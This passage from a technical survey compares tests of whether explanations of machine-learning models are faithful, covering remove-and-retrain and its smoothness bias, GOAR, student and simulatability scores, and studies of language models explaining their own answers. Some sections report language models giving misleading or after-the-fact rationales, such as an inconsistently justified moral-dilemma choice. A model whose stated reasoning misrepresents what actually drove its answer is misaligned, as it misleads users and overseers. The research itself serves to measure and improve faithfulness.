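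They conclude that integrated gradients fails on Swin, and suggest that the gradients may be uninformative along most of the path from the reference image to the real one, or that the effects of different features may cancel out. They illustrate cancellation with the function (x₁ − x₂)², explained at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a reference of 0 for both. The two inputs are equal all along the straight path, so the output stays at 0 and both inputs get a score of 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the path should help, and a version that does this reached 42.9% on Swin, the best result of all.

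Cai and colleagues' diagnosis may well be correct, but they blamed the test when ROAR ranked integrated gradients low and the explainer when their own test did the same. If theory doesn't predict the order of explainers on Swin, it is a poor guide to which test is right on CIFAR-10.

Madsen and colleagues also found that integrated gradants was not reliably better than plain gradients on text, although it took about 50 times as much computation. In their setup, integrated gradients can give negative scores and plain gradients can't, which complicates the comparison. In the sentence-pair task with the LSTM, the two explainers without negative scores got 37% and 19% on their faithfulness measure, and the two with negative scores got −11% and −14%. On film reviews, however, plain gradients got 3% and integrated gradients got 33%, so the sign doesn't explain all the differences.

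Zheng and colleagues use a better check. They take one explainer, mix increasing amounts of random noise into its maps, and test whether the scores get worse as the noise increases. No theory about which explainer is best is necessary. In the table, 1 means that a test put the maps in the right order and −1 that it reversed them:

| Explainer and images | ROAR | Keep and retrain | F-Fidelity, removing | F-Fidelity, keeping |
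|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM, ROAR tended to give better scores to noisier maps. The sign problem can't be the cause, because Zheng and colleagues define importance scores as never negative. Duplicated evidence and mask leakage are more likely. But keeping is not always safer. On boiler sensor readings, agreement with the correct order was 0.99 for ROAR, only 0.36 for keep-and-retrain, and 0.86 for F-Fidelity's keeping test.

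The noise check can't detect encoding. Suppose an explainer marks one corner of the picture for cats and another for dogs. Noise scrambles this code just as it scrambles a real explanation, so keep-and-retrain accuracy falls steadily and the test appears to work. The check also assumes the explainer was faithful before anyone added noise, and it doesn't show whether a test can compare two explainers.

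*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* avoids these assumptions by building pictures in which the part that determines the class is known. Each picture has a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, and only the digit determines the class. The gradients were large on both halves in ordinary networks, but only on the digit in networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the input. This matches the DiffROAR results on real photographs, where gradients ranked pixels well for the resistant networks and often badly for ordinary ones. However, knowing which half determines the class doesn't establish which half the network responds to. A network that has to look for a digit in both halves may be sensitive to changes in either, and then large gradients on both would describe it accurately.

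## Why blurrier importance maps score better

Blurring an importance map usually improves its remove-and-retrain score, even though blurring doesn't use the explained model and so shouldn't make the map describe that model better. Song and colleagues first reported this in 2023 and revised their paper for a workshop in 2026. They argue that maps score better on this test when their high importance values lie close together, regardless of which parts of the input the model used.

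### Processing cannot add information

The argument rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose a witness describes a suspect to a police officer, and an artist draws the suspect from the officer's notes alone. However skilled the artist is, the drawing can't contain more information about the suspect than the notes do. In symbols,

I(E;Ã) ≤ I(E;A),

where E is the explained model together with the explainer, A is the importance map, and Ã is the map after processing that uses only A. Song and colleagues hold the input picture fixed, because a map depends on the picture as well as on the model. The two sides are equal if someone could undo the processing, as when it only doubles every score.

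If ROAR measured information about the model, no such processing could improve the score. But ROAR rewards a map for removing information about the label, and the two kinds of information can diverge widely. Suppose the input is two fair coin tosses, x₁ and x₂, and the label equals x₁. The explained model is equally likely to be one that copies x₁, and is always right, or one that copies x₂, and is right half the time. A faithful map marks the toss that the model copies, so it carries one bit of information about the model. Now overwrite every map with one that marks x₁. The new map carries no information about the model, but removing the marked toss and retraining gives:

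| Map | Information about the model | Accuracy, model copies x₁ | Accuracy, model copies x₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 bit | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Always marks x₁ | 0 bits | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overwritten map scores better (lower accuracy is better) because x₁ happens to determine the label. A map that always marked x₂ would be just as uninformative about the model but would get the worst possible score, 100%. Processing can therefore improve a map's ROAR score if it suits the data.

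Training the evaluator model on the explained model's outputs reverses the result here. Accuracy is then 50% in both cases with the faithful map, but 50% in one case and 100% in the other with the overwritten map. This helps less with photographs, where an accurate model's outputs nearly match the true labels.

### Removing a block or scattered pixels

In photographs, the processing that suits the data is blurring. Song and colleagues show why with two random rankings that use neither the model nor the content of the picture. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. They retrained a ResNet-50 on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and got these accuracies:

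| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| One block | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A scattered pixel usually has neighbours of almost the same colour, so removing it loses little information. Even with 90% of the pixels removed this way, a photo of a bird still shows the whole bird coarsely. Removing a block takes out each pixel along with the neighbours that could have revealed its colour.

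The block's position probably contributes too. Any rectangle that covers at least half of a picture must cover its centre, where photographers tend to put the bird, whereas scattered removal is spread evenly across the picture. The comparison doesn't show how much of the fall from 0.71 to 0.28 comes from the block's shape and how much from its position.

### Blurring real maps

Song and colleagues then applied two filters to the maps of several explainers. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and they set its width (the standard deviation) to one pixel. A max filter replaces each score with the highest one in the surrounding 3-by-3-pixel square. They tested the filtered maps on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and the birds.

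Both filters generally improved the ROAR score, though the gains varied with the data set, the explainer and the share of pixels removed. Results were similar under ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours. The gains were largest on the bird data set, but results for Grad-CAM were inconsistent. Its coarse maps are already smooth when enlarged, so a slight blur hardly changes them.

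To measure smoothness, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores and is low for a blurry map. For each data set and removal level, they plotted accuracy against the total variation of the unprocessed maps. A straight line accounted for 83 to 96% of the variance in accuracy. A better explainer might also produce smoother maps, so this correlation alone doesn't establish that smoothness causes good scores. The filtering experiment is stronger causal evidence because it changes the smoothness of the same explainer's maps.

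The bias may explain part of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad in the original ROAR study, since both tended to remove whole objects. The study's bird photographs offer at most weak evidence that their maps did more than produce compact holes. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels on Birdsnap, the VarGrad version of plain gradients gave 55% accuracy, compared with 37% for random pixels. Compactness should lower accuracy in that test, because one small patch shows less of the scene than the same number of pixels spread across it. But the shape of the mask may also have helped to identify the species, and on ImageNet the same explainer did worse than random pixels, at 53% against 64%.

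### What survives the cut to a mask

Smoothing can't add information to a map, but it can change which information survives when the map is turned into a mask, a step that discards most of the scores. This is a good reply to the data processing argument because the evaluator model never receives the map, only a picture altered by the mask.

Suppose a model uses the fifth, sixth and seventh pixels in a row of nine, and a noisy explainer gives the row these scores:

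0, 0.9, 0, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.

With a budget of three, the mask contains the second, fifth and seventh pixels, so it includes a stray pixel, the second, and misses the sixth. If the tester first replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the stray pixel's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the sixth pixel's rises to 0.73. The mask then contains the fifth, sixth and seventh pixels, which are the three the model used. The scores around the sixth pixel were already evidence that the region mattered, but ranking each pixel by its own score alone ignored that evidence.

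In the 2023 version of the argument, Song and colleagues overlooked this possibility and concluded that a picture altered with the processed map can't contain more information about the explainer than one altered with the original map. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it compares the maps before the cut. In the 2026 abstract, they correctly make the narrower claim that a better ROAR ranking "is not, by itself, evidence" of more information about the model.

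Evidence also suggests that much of the fine detail in gradient maps is noise. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced this detail largely to max-pooling, which shrinks a network's internal picture by keeping only the largest value in each small region. The detail increased sharply at these steps even in an untrained network, so it can't come from what the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced it.

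They also checked whether the gradient's fine detail helps describe the model. They changed an input slightly, used the gradient to predict how the output would change, and measured the error. With the fine detail filtered out, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient, but it was much larger with shuffled gradients or random noise. This check uses no masks, so a preference for compact holes can't have affected it.

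Muzellec and colleagues tested the effect of filtering without retraining. Their score is the result of an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank picture in order of importance, minus the result of a deletion test. Filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. They chose the filter strength to maximize this score, though on different images. As a control, they also scored random maps. A smooth blob in a random position got −0.02, and the same pixels scattered over the picture got 0.04. Smoothness alone therefore brought no advantage in this test and cannot explain the gain from filtering.

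These results support the reply but don't settle how much of the gain in ROAR is real, because retraining changes which holes do the most damage. Without retraining, isolated holes disrupt the original network's predictions because it wasn't trained on images with holes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found this a problem for the usual random control and used Grad-CAM as a reference to make the comparison fairer. A retrained network learns to compensate for scattered holes, so compact ones do more damage.

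### An experiment to separate the two effects

To find out how much of the gain is real, a tester can compare each map with random masks of equal smoothness. A simple way to get them is to swap the explainer's own masks between pictures. A swapped mask has the same size and smoothness as the original, and on average the same position, but it doesn't depend on the picture it now covers. Swapping only within a class also preserves any class information in the masks, so mask leakage affects both sides of the comparison. The tester then retrains on the swapped data and subtracts the resulting score from the original score.

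Suppose removing half the pixels according to a plain map leaves 68% accuracy and using swapped masks leaves 71%, so the map has an advantage of 3 points. After the map is blurred, removing half the pixels leaves 45%. If swapped masks from the blurred maps leave 48%, the advantage is still 3 points, and the apparent gain of 23 points came from the masks' shape and position. If they leave 65%, the advantage has grown to 20 points, and blurring has helped the masks cover the evidence in each picture.

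A borrowed mask won't follow the outlines in its new picture, which can affect the score. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) found that explainers that select superpixels (patches that follow the edges in a picture) did worse than random selection when the test covered the selected patches. The paper suggests that covering these patches preserved the object's shape, while the random control covered smoother regions and distorted the object more. This did not happen when the test kept the selected patches instead. A blurred edge filter is a useful second control because it follows the picture's content without using the model.

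Even a large advantage over swapped masks shows only that the map marks evidence in the picture. To measure information about the *model*, a tester could take two models known to rely on different features, such as a watermark and the animal beside it. A separate classifier would then receive a picture and a mask and identify which model the mask came from. If it were more accurate with masks from blurred maps than from unblurred ones, blurring would have helped preserve information about the model when the map was cut to a mask. If it were less accurate while the ROAR score improved, the result would match the failure Song and colleagues describe.

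Muzellec and colleagues ran a weaker check of this kind by scrambling a network's weights. Some explainers' maps changed in response and others failed to, and filtering the maps didn't alter which explainers were in each group. So filtering doesn't erase the maps' dependence on the model, though the check doesn't show how much of that dependence remains in a mask.

### Moving the picture instead of deleting pixels

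Park and colleagues, including Seo from the smoothing study, object to deleting individual pixels at all, because the result depends on how the data are written down. Suppose a picture has two pixels, both with value 1 in class A and both with value −1 in class B. If we delete either pixel, we can still tell the class from the other. Now suppose we change only the coordinates, recording the same picture as the sum and difference of its pixels. The sum is 2 in class A and −2 in class B, while the difference is always 0, so deleting the sum removes all the evidence of the class.

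Their second objection is that deletion is all or nothing. Suppose two pictures from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in a second and hardly at all in a third. One explainer scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. Only the first explainer gets the proportions right, but with either one, accuracy doesn't fall until the tester has deleted both of the first two pixels.

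GOAR (Geometric Remove-and-Retrain) instead treats the map as a direction in which to move the whole picture:

1. Run the explainer on each picture to get a map of the same size.
2. Subtract the map from the picture, multiplied by a chosen strength.
3. Add a little random noise and clean up the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones.
4. Retrain on the altered pictures, repeat at greater strengths, and count every example that the evaluator models have misclassified so far.

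In the two-pixel example, subtracting the right direction moves both classes to the same point, and the evidence disappears. Moving them further separates them again on opposite sides, which is why GOAR counts errors cumulatively. The count can only rise, so it also accumulates errors from the randomness of retraining, and a random direction is still needed as a control.

The third step, the clean-up, prevents a new form of leakage. Subtracting a map leaves a pattern in the picture, and a retrained model can learn which patterns go with which class. When Park and colleagues omitted the clean-up, every explainer did worse than the random control, and gradient maps of the retrained models showed grid-like patterns. With the clean-up, GOAR separated the explainers clearly, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

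Park and colleagues also compared the tests on tables of data, using interpretable models such as logistic regression, where the weights show which features matter. They correlated each test's measured damage with the overlap between an explainer's top features and the true ones:

| Data | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

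The negative numbers are damaging for the other two tests, but the comparison favours GOAR because the weights in a logistic regression are the direction that changes the output fastest, which is what GOAR looks for. It is less clear that a map from LIME or a learned selector, which only ranks features, should be treated as a direction. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank individual pixels.

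GOAR needs a diffusion model trained on similar data. Cleaning up all of CIFAR-10 takes three to four minutes on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Doing this for seven explainers at ten strengths would take about four hours before any retraining, even though the pictures are small. Cai and colleagues add that with a generative model, the tester loses precise control over what they remove.

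GOAR may also be biased by smoothness. Park and colleagues warn that the diffusion model may fail to remove smooth, unnatural patterns. A blurry map could then leave a trace that helps the evaluator model, so GOAR might penalize smooth maps instead of favoring them.

### Controls to report

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the factors that may bias a ROAR score alongside the score itself. For images, a tester should report:

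- the total variation of each explainer's maps, plotted against accuracy;
- results for scattered random pixels, random blocks and masks swapped between pictures, all at the same removal levels;
- results for an edge filter, both plain and blurred;
- each explainer's score before and after the same fixed blur, and whether the ranking changes;
- any smoothing built into an explainer, and the data and score used to choose its strength.

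Swapped masks are the most important of these controls if there is only enough computing time for one. Each explainer needs its own set of swapped masks, which doubles the retraining but requires no new explanations. Blurring makes no sense for tables whose columns have no natural order, and the tester can swap masks there without worrying about smoothness. In time series, as in images, neighbouring values are often alike, so a random control should remove continuous stretches as well as isolated readings.

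## Tests that train a student on explanations

In a student test, the explained model acts as a teacher, and good explanations help a student learn to predict the teacher's outputs. The test deletes nothing from the input, so the shape of a removed region can't affect the score. Pruthi and colleagues compare the teacher to a graduate admissions committee. Applicants can study past applications and decisions, and good reasons for each decision would help them predict future ones. "We received far too many applications" would not help, because it fits every rejection.

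### Measuring what the student gains

The tester trains two students of the same design on n inputs, using the teacher's outputs as labels. One student also gets an explanation of each output. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, without explanations. A student's simulation accuracy is

A(S,T) = the share of new inputs x for which S(x) = T(x),

and the explainer's score is

A(student taught with explanations, T) − A(student taught without them, T).

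True labels play no part, so a student has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes to reach 100%.

An ordinary text classifier has no input for highlighted words, so Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of using them in training. Attention regularization adds a penalty that grows as the student's attention weights move away from the highlighted words. Multitask learning also trains the student to predict which words the explainer highlighted. The two tasks share most of the network, so learning to predict the highlights can improve classification.

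They first tried these methods on film reviews in which people had marked the persuasive passages. With 600 training reviews, attention regularization raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning left it at 75.2%. With 1,200 reviews, both methods helped. Accuracy tended to fall as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks (correlation −0.72).

For the main comparison, the teacher was a BERT sentiment classifier with 93.5% accuracy, and each of seven explainers highlighted 10% of the words in a review. Simulation accuracy for two of the students was:

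| Highlighted words | BERT student, attention regularization, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Position code | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Gradient size | 91.6% | 77.3% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 77.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 74.8% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
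| Attention weights | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The teacher's attention weights were the most useful explanations for the BERT student, and LIME's explanations didn't help. But LIME ranked first in deletion tests on the same task. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME did well there because it learns from sentences with words missing, which resemble the inputs in those tests.

The LSTM results show why a test needs a random control. Random highlights raised accuracy by 4.7 points, so most of the 7-point gain from attention weights may come from training on a second task. With 8,000 reviews, the gain from random highlights shrank to 1.3 points and the gain from attention weights to 3.2.

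The amount of training data generally matters, because a student with enough examples can learn without explanations. In a question-answering task, the teacher's explanations raised the student's F1 score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but not at all with 16,000. The choice of student also affects how the explainers rank. Across different students and training methods, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 reversed. When the researchers changed only settings such as the size and learning rate of one type of student, the correlation was 0.95. They recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

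### What withholding explanations blocks

The position code in the table is a deliberately worthless explanation. It highlights the first 10% of the words if the teacher's output is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. A student that could see the highlights during the test would get every answer right, but the student doesn't see them, so learning to read the code doesn't help. Attention regularization lowered the BERT student's accuracy by 8.7 points because it trained the student to concentrate on the opening of each review.

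Pruthi and colleagues conclude that explanations whose highlighted position encodes the sentiment don't beat the no-explanation control. But with the LSTM student, these explanations beat the control by 6.3 points with 4,000 reviews and 0.6 points with 8,000. The explanations can't have revealed any test answers, so the gain probably came from extra training on sentiment, since predicting the highlighted position means predicting the sentiment a second time.

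An explanation could also list all the teacher's weights, which a student with the same architecture could copy to score 100%. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only explanation formats that people can understand and by using students whose architectures differ from the teacher's.

Explanations can still give the student general hints about the task. The teacher was right 93.5% of the time, so a student that always knew the true sentiment, but nothing about the teacher, would match it on about 93.5% of reviews. Only one score in the table is higher. An explainer that used a dictionary to highlight words like "wonderful" and "dull" could therefore help a student considerably without using the teacher.

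In *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) show how much people can learn from such hints. They asked people to study labelled examples, rather than a model's outputs, and write down rules, such as that a mushroom with a pungent odour is poisonous. Other people then classified new examples using only the rules, and were right 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the people who wrote the rules. On tic-tac-toe boards, the readers did about 13% better than the writers, probably because they could use common sense.

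A tester can partly separate hints from explanations by reporting agreement on the inputs that the teacher gets wrong, where knowledge of the task leads the student to the wrong prediction. Pruthi and colleagues did something similar with people as students, choosing reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without highlights. They were right 68% of the time after studying LIME's highlights, 69% after attention weights and 75% after random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the advantage of attention weights for BERT students may not extend to people.

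### Explanations the student can read during the test

Language models often explain their answers in sentences, which users read alongside the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore let the student (which they call a simulator) read the explanation during the test. But if an explanation ends "so the answer is B", the student can simply copy the answer. They correct for this leak with a measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

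The simulator is a T5 language model that learns to predict the explained model's answer from the input and the explanation. During training, the researchers randomly hide one or the other, so that the simulator can also work from either alone. They then calculate the score as follows:

1. Have the simulator predict each answer from the explanation alone. If it is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
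2. Give the item +1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average these values separately over the leaking items (G₁) and the non-leaking items (G₀).
4. Take LAS = (G₀ + G₁)/2.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and the simulator gets 60% right from the question alone, both when the explanation reveals the answer and when it doesn't. Explainer A simply states the answer for 90 questions and writes nothing informative for the other 10. Explainer B always gives reasons, and half of its explanations are enough to identify the answer without the question.

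| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking items | 90 | 50 |
| Accuracy on leaking items | 60% → 100% | 60% → 90% |
| Accuracy on non-leaking items | 60% → 60% | 60% → 70% |
| Uncorrected gain | 36 points | 20 points |
| LAS | 20 points | 20 points |

The correction removes A's lead, because leaking more often no longer raises the score. But A still gets full credit for its gain on the leaking items, so it ties with an explainer that gives real reasons. Reporting leaking and non-leaking items separately would show that A's explanations add nothing when they don't state the answer.

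Pruthi and colleagues raise the related objection that the score becomes unreliable when nearly every explanation leaks. If A states the answer to 100 of 101 questions, the remaining question determines half the score. LAS is 70 if the explanation corrects the simulator on that question, 20 if it makes no difference and −30 if it misleads the simulator. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

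This matters because good explanations usually leak the answer. By the simulator's estimate, human-written explanations did so for about 85% of a set of commonsense questions and 97% of a set of sentence pairs. About 3% of the sentence pairs therefore determined half the score for that set.

Even so, LAS ranked explanations differently from raw accuracy. On the commonsense questions, the explanations that gave the simulator its highest accuracy, 92.3%, had a LAS of −1.3. Human explanations scored 14.7, and those from the best generation method scored 10.3. That method wrote an explanation for every possible answer, then had a classifier choose an answer using the explanations.

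The scores also depended on the simulator and on chance. When RoBERTa replaced T5 as the simulator, the LAS of human explanations for the sentence pairs fell from 4.3 to −1.1. One method scored −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7 across runs of the whole procedure with different random seeds.

Three of the researchers checked the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 items. Their results on which explanations leaked correlated with the simulator's at 0.53, but their item-by-item gains correlated at only 0.29. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, so asking people which explanations they prefer would reward leakage.

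### What a written rationale adds

LAS counts right and wrong predictions, so it can't distinguish an explanation that restates the answer from one that also gives a reason. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to measure only the new information. They first combine the question and the answer into an empty rationale, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator model learns to predict the answer from this sentence alone, and another learns to predict it from the sentence and the real rationale. The score is

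REV = log g(y | rationale, empty rationale) − log g′(y | empty rationale),

where y is the answer and g and g′ are the probabilities from the two evaluators. If the rationale raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, REV is 0.47 nats. A negative score means that the rationale points away from the answer.

On a set of commonsense questions, LAS and RQ, a similar measure that uses true labels, both gave the empty rationales high scores. REV gave them low scores, as its definition ensures. But the empty rationale already contains the answer. A perfect evaluator would always extract it, so no rationale could add information and every one would score zero or less. REV works only because its evaluators are imperfect, and a stronger evaluator could shrink the differences REV is meant to detect.

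*RORA* (2024) uses the same framework, which counts only usable information beyond a baseline. It aims to address leakage with evaluators that resist giveaways a small model could exploit.

Neither score establishes that a rationale is faithful. Chen and colleagues train their evaluators on human-written rationales and true answers, so a rationale scores high on REV if it adds new information that supports an answer. A model that chose "refrigerator" because it was the longest option could still write a good paragraph about cold and moisture, which would get a high score.

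### Explanations trained to teach

Once there is a score for teaching, a developer can train an explainer to maximize it. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this with two nested steps. In the inner step, the student adjusts its weights to reduce

simulation loss + β × explanation loss,

where the first term measures its disagreement with the teacher's outputs and the second measures how far its own explanations differ from the teacher's. In the outer step, the explainer changes in whatever way reduces the student's simulation loss on other inputs. The teacher itself never changes.

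Training the student in full after every change to the explainer would take too much computation. Fernandes and colleagues instead alternate single updates to the student and the explainer, and never reset the student. They report that students taught this way matched their teachers significantly better than students taught with ordinary gradient or attention maps, on tasks involving sentiment, images and translation quality.

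The result shows that the method teaches well but, as with L2X, the explainer was trained on this score, so the score isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. This explainer has fewer ways than L2X to raise its score without being faithful, because it only sets how much weight each of the teacher's attention heads gets. These heads are parallel units that each compute their own set of attention weights. The explainer can still favour heads that mark generally useful words over heads that had more effect on the teacher's output. Fernandes and colleagues found that the learned explanations resembled human ones more closely, but general hints about the task would also resemble human explanations.

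A fairer test would freeze the explainer after training and use it to teach new students of a different design, on inputs the explainer wasn't trained on. Planted features would provide a check that doesn't involve students.

Optimizing explanations for a simulator doesn't always work. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped a simulator, with a penalty for leaking the answer. In one case, leakage fell from 86% to 75%. But their more stable training method produced only one statistically significant change in leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) out of four.

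### Do language models' own explanations help predict them?

A capable language model can read an explanation and make predictions from it without special training, so testers now often prompt a model instead of training a student. *ConSim* does this to score explanations built from human-understandable concepts. Others have used the approach to test language models' explanations of their own answers.

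*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a version in which the observer reads a model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answer to a related question. As *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) summarizes the result, people found the explanations convincing, but this didn't correlate with how well they predicted the model. According to the later paper, observers may also use their own knowledge instead of the explanation. For example, suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

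Newer models have done better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models released in 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven data sets, including medical records, employee profiles and moral dilemmas. In most data sets, the two cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The tested model answered a yes-or-no question about the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

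The predictors saw the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that merely repeated it would add nothing. This deals with the plainest leak without sorting items into groups. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. This share ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, which scored higher than much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (both 28%).

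To find out how much of this came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The averages for the three largest or strongest models in each family were:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
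| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's. The paper describes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The explanations may still be faithful, because models that learned from similar text may weigh age and chest pain in similar ways. One model's reasons would then describe another's quite well.

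Some of the benefit also came from reducing false predictions of change. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Almost any explanation might reduce these errors, so it would be useful to compare the results with a rule that always predicts the original answer.

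Explanations helped stronger predictors less, adding about 5 points to the accuracy of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash and 11 to 12 points to that of the three weaker predictors. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were roughly 23% and 34%, a smaller but still clear difference. The predictors mostly agreed on which models explained themselves better, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

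The averages include some bad failures. For between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count can include cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car go straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Scores were lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, and one Gemma model scored −30% there, meaning that its explanations made predictions worse.

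### Rewarding explanations that predict

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this kind of test as a training signal. They reward a model when its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, lets a simulator predict its answer to an altered question. When the simulator predicts incorrectly, the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator succeeds, then trains on the new version. The baseline is a second simulator that sees only the original answer.

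In one set of experiments, the alteration removed a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The reasoning should mention the cue if and only if the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts score this with the geometric mean of two rates, the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies. Training raised the score of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points. On sentence pairs, the simulator identified 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. The answer-only baseline stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

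When the altered questions were more varied, such as asking for the least instead of the most, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four data sets, the answer-only simulator also improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable and its reasoning contributed little to the gain.

The trained models also reported cues they had not met in training, so they had learned more than a list of phrases. But training on cues didn't help with the varied questions, and training on those questions didn't help with cues. A model trained to report cues in favour of an answer hardly improved at reporting cues against one, with its score rising from 53% to 57%. The models seem to have learned to mention a certain kind of influence, rather than to describe their own reasoning in general. Cue tests may also become less useful, since Mayne and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 had already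 begun to ignore such cues reliably.

### Copying a network into a simple surrogate

The student can also be the explanation itself, as in surrogate distillation. A tester trains a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to imitate a network, then reads the simple model's weights as an explanation of the network. Testers usually measure success by the agreement between the two models, which is the same quantity as simulation accuracy.

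A simple rule can agree with a network on most cases and still miss what makes the network worth using. Suppose the rule gets 85 of 100 loan decisions right, the network gets 90 right, and they differ only on the five cases that the network alone gets right. The rule agrees with the network 95% of the time, but it doesn't explain any of the five decisions that make the network more accurate.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a more extreme case in data on medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs (R² = 0.92) but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. The network itself had an R² of 0.87 on the real costs, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on them had an R² of 0.78.

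Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage came from behaviour that the surrogate missed. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the ordinary linear model. If the network had predicted the true average cost for every kind of customer, its best linear imitation would have been the same as the best linear fit to the costs, and the two linear models would have performed equally well. The surrogate probably also copied some of the network's errors. An accurate account of the network should include those errors, but the ordinary linear model is a better guide to what drives insurance costs.

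## Rebuilding hidden activations from written explanations

Student tests score an explanation by how well it helps a second model predict the explained model's outputs. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes part of the explained model's internal state in English, another rebuilds that part from the description alone, and the accuracy of the rebuild is the description's score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic uses it to audit its own models before release.

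### From numbers to words and back

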